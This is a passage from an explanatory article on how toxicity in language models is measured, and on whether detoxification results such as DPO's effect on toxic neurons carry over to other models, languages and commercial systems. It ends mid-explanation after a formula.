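# Testing whether toxicity findings carry over to other languages, cultures and commercial systems

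## How toxicity in language models is measured

A language model is a program that learns to continue text from a very large collection of human writing, much of it from the web. This writing includes insults, slurs and threats, and the model sometimes produces them too, even when nobody asked for them. Researchers call this output toxic. Since about 2020 they have measured it at scale, mostly with English prompts and usually with an automatic classifier that labels which outputs are toxic.

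A study showing that a training method makes one model's English output less toxic does not establish whether the method would have the same effect in Hindi or in a commercial chatbot. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating any single study as informative about one specific configuration. It also recommends that researchers state which people, tasks and AI systems they expect a finding to hold for.

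### From a prompt to a score

Most studies take their definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a free scoring service run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. The service will operate only until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) question the part about leaving in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the service. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there. They also note that Jigsaw's instructions to its raters were looser than the public definition and let them label a comment toxic for rudeness alone. A score therefore reflects how objectionable people found similar comments, and only loosely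 whether anyone would leave.

The usual procedure comes from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), which collected sentences from English web pages linked on Reddit, scored them from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, and drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of that scale. Toxic sentences are rare on the web, so this put far more of them into the dataset than a random sample would have. The paper then split each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt, which was about twelve tokens (words or pieces of words) long on average. About 22,000 of the 100,000 prompts score 0.5 or higher on their own, and the paper reports results for these "toxic prompts" separately.

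The model received each prompt and wrote a continuation of up to 20 tokens. Models choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different continuations, and Gehman and colleagues generated 25 for each prompt. They scored each continuation with Perspective API and counted it as toxic if it scored 0.5 or more.

GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the non-toxic prompts. The share was 50% for GPT-3 and 60% for the older GPT-1. With toxic prompts, the share was between 82% and 90% for all five configurations in the study.

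### Three ways to sum up the scores

Three metrics are commonly used to reduce the 25 scores for each of 100,000 prompts to a single overall figure. In their definitions, *P* is the set of prompts, *K* is the number of continuations per prompt, and *t*(*c*) is the score of continuation *c*.

Expected maximum toxicity takes the worst continuation of each prompt and averages over prompts:

$$\text{EMT} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \max_{i \le K} t(c_{p,i})$$

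Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation reaches the threshold θ, usually 0.5:

$$\text{TP} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_{i \le K} t(c_{p,i}) \ge \theta\right]$$

Average toxicity is the mean over everything:

$$\text{AT} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} t(c_{p,i})$$

Take two prompts with four continuations each.

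| | Scores | Highest | Any at 0.5 or above? | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.6 | yes (1) | 0.3 |
| Prompt B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.4 | no (0) | 0.2 |
| Average over prompts | | **0.5** | **0.5** | **0.25** |

Expected maximum toxicity is 0.5, toxicity probability is 0.5 and average toxicity is 0.25. Raising the threshold to 0.7 reduces toxicity probability to zero but does not change the other two figures.

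The number of continuations matters just as much. Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability rise with *K*, because each extra draw is another chance of a high score, while average toxicity has no such tendency. In a small replication, *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) ran GPT-2 on part of the same dataset but drew only one continuation per prompt. About 4.2% of the continuations from non-toxic prompts scored above 0.5, whereas in 2020, 48% of such prompts produced at least one continuation above 0.5 in 25 draws. If every prompt carried the same 4.2% risk on each draw, 25 draws would produce a toxic text for 1 − 0.958²⁵ of the prompts, or about 66%. The true share should be lower, because some prompts are much riskier than others. The comparison can only be rough, since the replication is small and its scores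 come from a later version of the classifier. A reader who compared the 4.2% and 48% figures without knowing the number of draws might easily conclude that GPT-2 had become less toxic.

Two measures with the same name can be different quantities. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) uses "toxicity probability" for an average score expressed as a percentage, which is not the quantity described above.

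The choice of metric can change which model looks most toxic. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extended the procedure to 17 languages and compared six multilingual models. In high-resource languages, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo had the highest average toxicity (0.197) but the lowest toxicity probability (0.264). One possible reason is that its ten continuations of a prompt resembled one another, so it was less likely that one would be much more toxic than the rest. Length may also affect the scores. The model with the lowest average, bloomz-560m, wrote continuations of about 96 characters, compared with 524 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and Jain and colleagues suspect that it scored well because its completions were short and of poor quality.

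### Models, products and languages

A base model is trained only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model is trained further on examples of following instructions. Preference tuning then trains a model to favour responses that people, or another model, preferred to the alternatives; direct preference optimisation (DPO) is one method. Across the 62 models that Jain and colleagues tested, base models had the highest average toxicity, at 0.281. Both kinds of tuned model scored about 0.4 standard deviations lower and barely differed from each other.

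All the models in the 2020 study were base models, so its 48% figure is a poor guide to a present-day chatbot. Further training can also change how toxic a tuned model's output is. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) used 1,200 of the toxic English prompts to compare instruction-tuned models with versions that developers had trained further to reason step by step. When the models were trained to imitate written-out reasoning, the expected-toxicity score rose from 17.7% to 41.9%. It still rose, from 13.5% to 40.9%, with a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes a conversation) to avoid toxic content.

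Anyone can download, inspect and change the parameters of an open-weight model. A commercial system is closed and usually includes more than a model. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as one or more models combined with other parts, such as a chat interface and content filters. The difference between a model and a system matters for the company in the example above because Jain and colleagues switched off the safety settings when they tested GPT-3.5-Turbo. Their figures therefore describe the model, and a customer using a product built on it might see very different results. Kini and colleagues found no toxicity evaluations in developers' technical reports on eight models or model families, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

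High-resource languages, with English at the extreme, have more text and labelled data for training than low-resource ones. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) reports that preference-tuning data also remain concentrated in a small set of high-resource languages. "Low-resource" is often a relative term. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* covers the 17 languages that Perspective API could score, all of which have at least moderate resources by a common classification. Jain and colleagues use "low-resource" for the languages with the fewest resources in that group. They had no scorer for most of the world's languages.

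### Six choices behind every result

Any toxicity figure depends on the prompts and sampling settings, the language, the model, the scorer, the people whose ratings trained the scorer, and the date of scoring. The two benchmarks differ on nearly all six, although they look like the same test in different languages.

| Choice | Gehman and colleagues | Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Half-sentences, about 12 tokens; 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens | Half-documents, about 400 tokens; 10 continuations of up to 512 tokens |
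| Language | English | 17 languages, with about 17% of prompts machine-translated |
| Model | Five configurations of base models | 62 base, instruction-tuned and preference-tuned models |
| Scorer | Perspective API, then a convolutional network | Perspective API, by then mostly a multilingual transformer |
| Raters | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Date | 2020 | 2024 at the latest |

Differences between numbers in the left and right columns can't safely be put down to language. Comparisons within the right-hand column are fairer. Every multilingual model tested there gave highly toxic continuations in Hindi and Czech, and the lowest scores came in Russian and Dutch. That is some evidence for the person in Delhi, but it assumes that a score of 0.5 means the same in Hindi as in English. Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which Perspective API gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same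 insult in English 0.97.

Even in English, the scorer only approximates human judgement. Gehman and colleagues checked it against their own judgement on 100 web documents and 100 texts by GPT-2. They agreed with it on 88% of the documents but only 80% of the machine-written texts, which are the kind the benchmark scores. For *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), 15 people rated each of 521 sentences for toxicity from 1 to 7. Perspective API's scores were 0.82 points below the human average, and those of Detoxify, an open classifier, were 1.03 points below. Language models acting as judges were off by 0.16 points on average. Some of the classifiers' shortfall may come from converting their output to the seven-point scale, because the probability that a text is toxic need not match how toxic people find it. Still, a team that switched scorers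 partway through a project would probably measure a change in toxicity even if no model had changed.

The human ratings that scorers are meant to match also depend somewhat on who the raters are. On Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the raters in that study reached 0.68 for toxicity and 0.86 for whether a sentence was positive or negative in tone. Nobody outside Jigsaw can say how much the choice of raters affected the ratings for Perspective API, because the company did not document who they were.

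Perspective API scores also depend on when a text is scored, because Jigsaw retrained the service from time to time, often without notice. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the unchanged prompts from RealToxicityPrompts (2020) in February 2023. The number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676.

### Four kinds of finding

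How much this matters depends on which kind of finding someone wants to carry over. A finding can be a level ("GPT-2 has a toxicity probability of 0.48"), a ranking ("GPT-1 is more toxic than GPT-2"), the direction of an effect ("Further training on non-toxic text makes GPT-2 less toxic") or a mechanism (an account of why that training works). *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) similarly distinguishes between what a benchmark can show about one model's expected error, about how models compare, and about whether a training method yields better models.

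A measured toxicity level depends on all six choices, and there is no good reason to expect it to stay the same if any of them changes.

Rankings should be more reliable than the scores themselves, provided that changes in the classifier affect every model equally. A classifier that scores everything 0.1 too low, for example, doesn't change the order. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the 37 models on HELM, a public leaderboard, one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd on the share of its continuations that were toxic, while the least toxic models hardly moved. HELM had added models over several months without rescoring the earlier ones, so older entries had scores from an older, harsher version of the classifier.

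For the direction of an effect, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, supply a useful definition. Let ψ be a training recipe, meaning everything a developer controls in making a model, and let *a* be a change to it. The effect of the change on an outcome *y*, such as a toxicity score, is

$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[y(a) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\varnothing) \mid \psi]$$

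that is, the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it. The recipe sits inside the formula, so a different model may have a different τ. External validity, in their terms, is the question of how far apart the two are. Measuring toxicity in Hindi instead of English changes *y*, which can alter τ as well. Often, though, a reader needs only the sign. Gehman and colleagues found that further training on non-toxic text cut GPT-2's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.48 to 0.23, and that training on toxic text raised it to 0.77. Another model might start at 0.10 and fall to 0.08, and the direction would have carried over even though neither number did. Whether it does carry over is something experiments on the first model cannot settle. König and colleagues cite many cases in which small models predicted the behaviour of larger ones made to the same recipe,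 and many in which the prediction failed once the recipe changed.

A mechanism is the hardest of the four to establish. Gehman and colleagues concluded that models acquire toxicity from their training text, partly because a model called CTRL, writing without a prompt, was clearly less toxic when they steered it towards the style of Wikipedia. Given non-toxic prompts from the web, CTRL had a toxicity probability of 0.44 in its Wikipedia style and 0.50 in its ordinary web style. The explanation still held, but it accounted for much less once a prompt set the tone.

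Knowing how a training method reduces toxicity helps researchers predict where else it will work. If the method teaches a model to avoid certain English words, there is little reason to expect much effect in Hindi, but there is reason to expect one if it changes something the model uses in every language. Researchers can examine the inside of an open-weight model to find out which is happening, but with a commercial system they can study only the output.

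## Repeating a one-model result in other models

Researchers have looked inside open-weight models to find out how DPO reduces toxicity. The first explanation came from one small model, GPT-2 Medium. A later study tested it on four models and found that most of the effect had other causes, even in GPT-2 Medium. The claim that toxic training text makes a model easier to detoxify is still based on one model. But a set of detoxifying texts made with GPT-2 XL has worked on three other model families.

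### How DPO works

DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. When the aim is to reduce toxicity, the preferred response is the non-toxic one. The method keeps a frozen copy of the original model and compares the model in training with it. For a prompt *x* and a response *y*, let

$$r(x, y) = \log p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$$

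where p_new is the probability of the response under the model in training and p_old is its probability under the frozen copy. The value is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(x, y_+) - r(x, y_-)\,]\big)$$

where *y*₊ is the preferred response, *y*₋ is the rejected one, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. Before training, both values of *r* are zero and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.626 with β at 0.1.

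Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, made 24,576 pairs of preferred and rejected responses to train GPT-2 Medium with DPO. They let the model continue Wikipedia sentences as usual to get the preferred responses, and steered it towards toxic text to get the rejected ones. They then tested the model on 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that tend to produce extremely toxic continuations. DPO lowered the Perspective API toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208.

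### The toxic neurons of GPT-2 Medium

To explain the drop, Lee and colleagues looked at the model's neurons. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, and for each token it carries forward a list of 1,024 numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Part of each layer is a block of 4,096 neurons, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each neuron has a value vector **v**, a fixed list of numbers that it can add to the running list. Its activation *m*, which depends on the text so far, sets how much of the vector it adds:

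$$\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i m_i \mathbf{v}_i$$

Adding a neuron's value vector makes some next words more likely and others less likely, so researchers can list the words that the neuron promotes. In GPT-2 Medium, some neurons promote mostly swear words or insults.

Lee and colleagues found these neurons with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal numbers whether a text is toxic. They trained it on most of 561,808 labelled online comments, and it classified 94% of the rest correctly. The probe's weights, like each value vector, are a list of 1,024 numbers that can be read as a direction, so the researchers measured how closely each value vector's direction matched the probe's. They treated the 128 closest vectors as toxic. Subtracting one of these from the running list in the last layer lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

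DPO left the value vectors almost unchanged but lowered the toxic neurons' activations. Lee and colleagues concluded that many tiny changes in earlier layers shift the running list so that it no longer activates the toxic neurons. The neurons were still there, and the researchers brought the toxicity back with a tenfold increase in the weights that determine when seven of them activate. The score rose to 0.458.

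In that last experiment, amplifying seven neurons was enough to make the tuned model toxic again, but this doesn't show that DPO had reduced toxicity by damping them. DPO could have worked mainly through other changes, and amplifying the neurons could have overridden those changes.

### The same test on four models

Activation patching can distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers take the original model and replace the activations of chosen neurons with their average values after DPO, without intervening on anything else. If damping the toxic neurons explains DPO's effect, patching them alone should lower toxicity about as much as DPO does.

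Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, ran this test on GPT-2 Medium, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, from the French company Mistral. Andrew Lee, the lead author of the first study, was one of the team. They trained a probe for each model, patched the 256 neurons closest to its direction, and calculated

$$\text{share explained} = \frac{T_{\text{original}} - T_{\text{patched}}}{T_{\text{original}} - T_{\text{DPO}}}$$

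where *T* is the toxicity score. For GPT-2 Medium this is (0.545 − 0.465) / (0.545 − 0.210), or 0.080 / 0.335, which is 24%. For Llama-3.1-8B it is 0.008 / 0.255, or 3%.

| Toxicity score | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
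| **Share of DPO's effect** | **24%** | **3%** | **2.5%** | **16%** |
| Four neuron groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

The GPT-2 column matters most for the original explanation, which came from studying that model. Toxic neurons accounted for only a quarter of the effect there, so the explanation was incomplete even for GPT-2. If Yang and colleagues had tested only the three newer models, readers could reasonably have concluded that DPO works by damping toxic neurons in GPT-2 and by some other means in newer models.

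The share also varies a good deal between models, and size doesn't obviously explain why. Mistral-7B has about as many neurons as Llama-3.1-8B but a share five times as high, and the much smaller Gemma-2-2B has the lowest share of all. Using a fixed 256 neurons might still lower the share in larger models, because 256 is a smaller fraction of their MLP neurons (about 0.26% in GPT-2 Medium and 0.06% in Llama-3.1-8B).

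Yang and colleagues scored the outputs with Detoxify instead of Perspective API. On the same prompts, GPT-2 Medium therefore starts with a toxicity score of 0.545 in their study and 0.453 in the earlier one. DPO cut the score by 61% on one scorer and 54% on the other. The direction of the effect and, roughly, its relative size carried over better than the absolute scores did.

### What recurred in all four

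Yang and colleagues then looked at every neuron that wrote less in the toxic direction after DPO, which was slightly more than half of them. A neuron's value vector can point towards the toxic direction or away from it. Its activation can be positive or slightly negative, since the activation functions in these models let small negative values through. That gives four groups:

- toxic-pointing neurons with positive activations, the only group that the first study considered;
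- toxic-pointing neurons with negative activations;
- neurons that point away from toxicity, with positive activations;
- neurons that point away from toxicity, with negative activations.

In all four models, DPO lowered the activations of the toxic-pointing neurons and raised those of the neurons pointing away.

Some of this agreement follows from the definitions. Two signs always give four combinations, and if a toxic-pointing neuron writes less toxicity than before while its value vector stays the same, its activation must have fallen. The patching results are more informative. Yang and colleagues patched the groups one after another, and the toxicity score fell at every step in every model. With all four groups patched, the score fell further than under DPO in GPT-2 Medium and Mistral-7B, and 85% to 94% as far in the other two models. The selection of neurons also contributes to these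 drops, because it leaves out those that DPO had pushed toward more toxicity.

A separate experiment avoids that problem because it uses no information from the tuned model. The team changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%, raising or lowering each one according to the direction of its value vector. This lowered toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, though text quality fell somewhat. Small changes spread over many neurons are evidently enough to reduce toxicity as much as DPO does.

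*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) also found that DPO makes small changes across many tokens and layers. The paper's own method, which also reduces toxicity, changes mainly the deeper layers and almost only at the toxic tokens. The spread-out changes therefore seem to come from DPO rather than from detoxification in general. Lee and colleagues suspect that the comparison with the frozen copy causes them, because it discourages large changes.

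All four models in the patching study were base models, and all were trained on the same kind of English pairs. English DPO training also lowers toxicity in other languages, by varying amounts, but we can't tell from these experiments whether the same neurons are involved.

### Toxic text in the training data

Developers often filter toxic text out of pretraining data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that this can backfire, because a model that has seen little toxic text is harder to detoxify later. Their reasoning starts from the fact that a model has to represent more features than its internal lists have dimensions, so the directions that stand for different features overlap. They define the entanglement of feature *i* as its largest overlap with any other feature:

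$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_j|$$

Here each **v** is a direction of length 1. If toxicity is heavily entangled with a harmless feature, pushing the model away from toxicity also damages that feature. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, Li and colleagues found that a rare feature became less entangled as they added more examples of it.

They then trained Olmo-1B, a fully open model with about a billion parameters, on six mixtures of text. Each mixture contained the same amount of C4, a filtered collection of web pages, plus enough text from the forum 4chan to make up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the total. The mixtures ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and the team trained two models on each, using different random seeds.

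The team then tried several ways to detoxify the models. The simplest was a prompt asking for respectful output. Another was steering, which shifts a model's activations away from the toxic direction while it writes, and the team tried it at three strengths. They also fine-tuned the models on example responses and trained them with DPO, using general-purpose data for both. The table gives Perspective API scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) and ToxiGen, which consists of statements about minority groups. The loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better.

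| Treatment | ToxiGen, 0% → 10% 4chan | RTP, 0% → 10% 4chan | Loss, 0% → 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 → 49.5 | 31.2 → 46.1 | 2.60 → 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 → 29.1 | 31.0 → 24.8 | 2.62 → 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 → 16.3 | 24.8 → 20.1 | 2.63 → 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 → 8.2 | 20.4 → 14.3 | 2.72 → 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 → 2.6 | 13.3 → 7.1 | 2.88 → 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 → 37.6 | 28.0 → 25.8 | 2.68 → 2.71 |
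| DPO | 38.9 → 27.5 | 29.7 → 13.0 | 2.71 → 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model with 10% 4chan text was more toxic than the clean one. It was less toxic than the clean one after every treatment in this experiment, but the difference ranged from under two points for fine-tuning to 20 points for weak steering on the same prompts.

Comparing the steering rows at equal strength somewhat overstates the 4chan model's advantage, because the same strength raises its loss more. A fairer comparison is between the 4chan model with medium steering (loss 2.85) and the clean model with strong steering (2.88). The 4chan model still does much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on RTP (14.3 against 13.3). The DPO result is more convincing, since the losses are nearly equal and the 4chan model's RTP score is less than half the clean model's.

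Under steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan text and rose at higher percentages. The best percentage is less clear for DPO, which had a lower toxicity score on RTP at 10% than at 15% (13.0 versus 13.2), but a lower score on ToxiGen at 15% (26.9 versus 27.5). Two seeds per mixture are too few to tell whether such small differences are real. Li and colleagues present 10% as the best value for their small models and say that practitioners should determine their own.

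Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment in another model family, on larger models, or with the trillions of tokens that commercial developers use. Both the clean and the toxic text were overwhelmingly English. Commercial developers also put their models through much longer post-training, which might remove the difference or enlarge it. 4chan text is more informal and argumentative than C4, as well as more toxic, so a replication should include a control with equally informal but civil forum text.

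Two later studies examined related questions, but neither confirms or refutes the 4chan result. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text related to biological threats from pretraining data gave lasting protection against misuse. The paper contrasts this with results from Li and colleagues and from Maini and colleagues, in which filtering out harmful text sometimes left safety-tuned models easier to attack. It suggests that filtering works for knowledge a model should lack, but less well for behaviour such as toxicity. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that removing individual tokens about an unwanted subject made it easier to train a model to refuse questions on that subject, while removing whole documents did not help. The paper's explanation is that the model learns to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. A model can hardly do this for toxicity,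 because most words in a toxic sentence also occur in harmless ones.

### A detoxifying text that works on other models

Many detoxification methods have to be rebuilt for each model because they alter its weights or its choice of tokens. Text can be reused across models because any model can train on it. In *UNIDETOX*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) used GPT-2 XL to write a set of texts that would detoxify other models.

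They first made a toxic copy of GPT-2 XL by training it on 25,150 examples of hate speech. They then generated text that the original model finds likely and the toxic copy finds unlikely, using the score

$$s(x) = \log p_{\text{base}}(x) - \log p_{\text{toxic}}(x)$$

To keep the text readable, they excluded any token less than a tenth as probable as the original model's most probable token. This produced 640 texts of up to 256 tokens each, which look like ordinary web pages, including one about a motorcycle tour and one about climate models.

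There is a mathematical reason to expect these texts to detoxify GPT-2 XL. Write τ for the difference in parameters between the toxic copy and the original. If τ is small, then

$$s(x) \approx -\tau^\top \nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in which training on *x* moves the model's parameters, so training on a high-scoring text moves GPT-2 XL away from its toxic copy. But τ describes GPT-2 XL's parameters and has no meaning in a model with different ones. The derivation therefore doesn't guarantee that the texts will work in other models, and only an experiment could show whether they do.

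Lu and colleagues chose the training settings using GPT-2 XL, then used the same settings and texts for OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B. They prompted each model with ToxiGen statements and drew 25 continuations per prompt. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) later reran the method in *Detoxification for LLM* as a baseline for their own method. The table shows toxicity probability, scored with Detoxify, for the kinds of group that appeared in the hate speech data. The last column shows accuracy in the original study on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

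| Model | Lu and colleagues | Shao and colleagues | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.78 → 0.28 | 0.79 → 0.26 | 34.4% → 30.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 0.60 → 0.33 | 0.59 → 0.31 | 39.3% → 34.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.58 → 0.29 | 0.59 → 0.28 | 41.7% → 36.3% |

The two teams got nearly identical figures. Lu and colleagues also saw reductions in all three models on statements about people with disabilities, a category missing from the hate speech data. The reductions held when they rescored the outputs with Perspective API. Toxicity probability then fell from 0.42 to 0.14 in LLaMA2-7B, which is from a different model family, but only from 0.41 to 0.25 in GPT-2 XL, which had written the texts.

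They also reduced the models' margin over random guessing on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, by between a third and nearly half. The models' continuations became more repetitive too. In LLaMA2-7B, a measure of how many different two-word sequences appeared across a prompt's 25 continuations fell from 0.42 to 0.24. More repetition could lower toxicity probability by itself, as may have happened with GPT-3.5-Turbo. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a long safety instruction reduced the same measure to 0.17 and left toxicity probability at 0.58.

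The transfer also depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. At a fifth of the rate used for the table, toxicity probability in LLaMA2-7B fell only from 0.58 to 0.55. Training on ordinary GPT-2 XL text at this lower rate gave 0.57, so the special texts added very little. The gap was wider with Perspective API, at 0.35 for the special texts and 0.42 for ordinary text. Lu and colleagues did not report the ordinary-text control at the higher rate, where the large reductions occurred. Their results show that the procedure works in other model families, but not how much of the effect comes from the contrast with a toxic model.

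Results for LLaMA2-7B-chat, the instruction-tuned version, were mixed. At the lower rate, toxicity probability rose from 0.39 to 0.44. At the higher rate, it fell from 0.26 to 0.13 on the disability statements, but MMLU accuracy dropped seven points.

### What to vary in a replication

A replicator must first decide whether to test an effect or a mechanism. To confirm that the GPT-2 XL texts reduce toxicity, it is enough to show that they lower a new model's toxicity scores more than ordinary text does. Testing a claim about mechanism requires intervening on the model's internals, for example by patching, and therefore requires an open-weight model. It also requires a definition of "the same mechanism". *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways in which components of two models may correspond: they do the same job, appear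 at the same point in training, sit in similar places, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy similar regions of the space of weights. Toxic-pointing neurons exist in all four models that Yang and colleagues studied, so they correspond in the first sense, but their share of DPO's effect ranged from 2.5% to 24%. A replicator should therefore state beforehand how large a share would support the explanation.

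The choice of models determines what a comparison can show. GPT-2 Medium and Llama-3.1-8B differ in size, age, training data and design, so comparing them can show that a result varies but not why. Comparing two sizes from one family is a better way to isolate the effect of size, which matters because Jain and colleagues found that larger models tended to be more toxic. To find out how widely a result holds, it is better to test several families, though the sample may still be narrow. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that nearly all research in the field covers three model families, and that it is still unclear how far the conclusions apply to others.

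Variation between random seeds provides a baseline for these comparisons. Trott examined nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data. The component he studied, which attends to the preceding token, emerged after roughly two billion training tokens in nearly all of them. Its position in the network varied more than its timing, even between models of the same size. If a finding differs no more between two families than between seeds, there is no reason to attribute the difference to the family.

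Training stage deserves the same attention, as the chat version of LLaMA2-7B showed. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) offers a good design for this. It compared models that finished pretraining on either safety-related text or web text and then received the same fine-tuning and DPO, with three seeds each. The safety text had only 219 million tokens, so the researchers repeated it to reach 500 million. To test whether repetition caused the effect on refusals, they also ran a version with a single pass. Most of the effect remained, so repetition was not the main cause.

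Finally, a replicator must choose between keeping the original settings and tuning them again for each model. This choice can matter a lot, as results for DExperts show. The method steers each choice of token away from what a toxic model would write. Surana and colleagues found that it cut the share of GPT-2 outputs scoring 0.5 or more for toxicity from 4.2% to zero. Shao and colleagues used different prompts, with 25 continuations each, and found that toxicity probability fell only from 0.54 to 0.48 in GPT-2 XL, but from 0.59 to 0.29 in Falcon-7B. To keep the text fluent, Lu and colleagues had to set the strength of DExperts at 0.1 for GPT-2 XL and 1.8 for OPT-6.7B. Keeping the original settings tests whether someone can apply the method to a new model as it stands, while tuning again tests whether it can work there at all. A method that fails with the original settings may well work after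 tuning.

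## Why detoxification in English reaches some languages more than others

Most data for detoxifying language models are in English, so a developer who tunes a multilingual model on them will want to know whether its output also becomes less toxic in languages such as Korean or Hindi. Preference tuning in English usually helps in the other languages researchers have tested, but by quite different amounts, and only part of the variation has a good explanation. Refusing harmful requests is a separate skill that carries over from English much less reliably.

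### English training, 17 languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used the 24,576 English pairs that Lee and colleagues had made for GPT-2 Medium to train six other models with DPO. They tested the models on RTP-LX, a set of about 1,000 toxic prompts that professionals translated from RealToxicityPrompts or wrote for a particular language. Each model wrote 25 continuations of 20 tokens per prompt, and Perspective API scored the continuations in the 17 languages it supports, including English. The table shows toxicity probability averaged over those languages.

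| Model | What the team trained | Before DPO | After DPO | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | All parameters | 46.8% | 3.9% | 92% |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | All parameters | 45.6% | 6.3% | 86% |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | Adapters | 49.2% | 14.5% | 71% |
| Llama2 (7B) | Adapters | 55.5% | 21.4% | 61% |
| Llama3 (8B) | Adapters | 64.2% | 20.1% | 69% |
| Aya-23 (8B) | Adapters | 56.8% | 23.2% | 59% |

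Toxicity fell substantially even in the two Llama models, whose pretraining text was mostly English. The continuations also became less predictable to a separate language model, which is a common sign of worse fluency. Some of this unpredictability is expected, because about 40% of the prompts contain toxic words and a polite continuation of an insult is more surprising than another insult.

The larger models improved less, but size may not be the reason. For the models with seven or eight billion parameters, the team trained only adapters, small added matrices that amount to less than 2% of the parameters. When they trained BLOOM-1.7B once in full and once with only adapters, the adapter version stayed more toxic. Adapters therefore explain at least part of the gap, and it's unclear from these results whether size also has an effect.

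The averages also don't show how much the reduction varied between languages. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Some of these differences may come from the scorer, Perspective API, which is not equally accurate in every language.

### Toxic neurons shared between languages

Li, Yong and Bach looked for the mechanism in mGPT, building on the earlier account of toxic neurons in GPT-2 Medium. They used the same kind of probe, also trained on English comments, to find the 100 closest neurons, then kept the 36 that were active on average while the model continued toxic English prompts. These 36 are about one in 5,500 of mGPT's 196,608 neurons (24 layers of 8,192).

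Many of the 36 promote related words in several languages at once. One makes sexual words more likely in English, Malay, Arabic and Russian. Others have no obvious connection to toxicity, including one that promotes "dreams", "love" and "magic".

There is a simple reason why such neurons could carry a training effect from one language to another. A neuron's activation depends on how well the model's running list of numbers, **x**, matches a fixed vector **k** that belongs to the neuron:

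$$a = \sigma(\mathbf{k} \cdot \mathbf{x})$$

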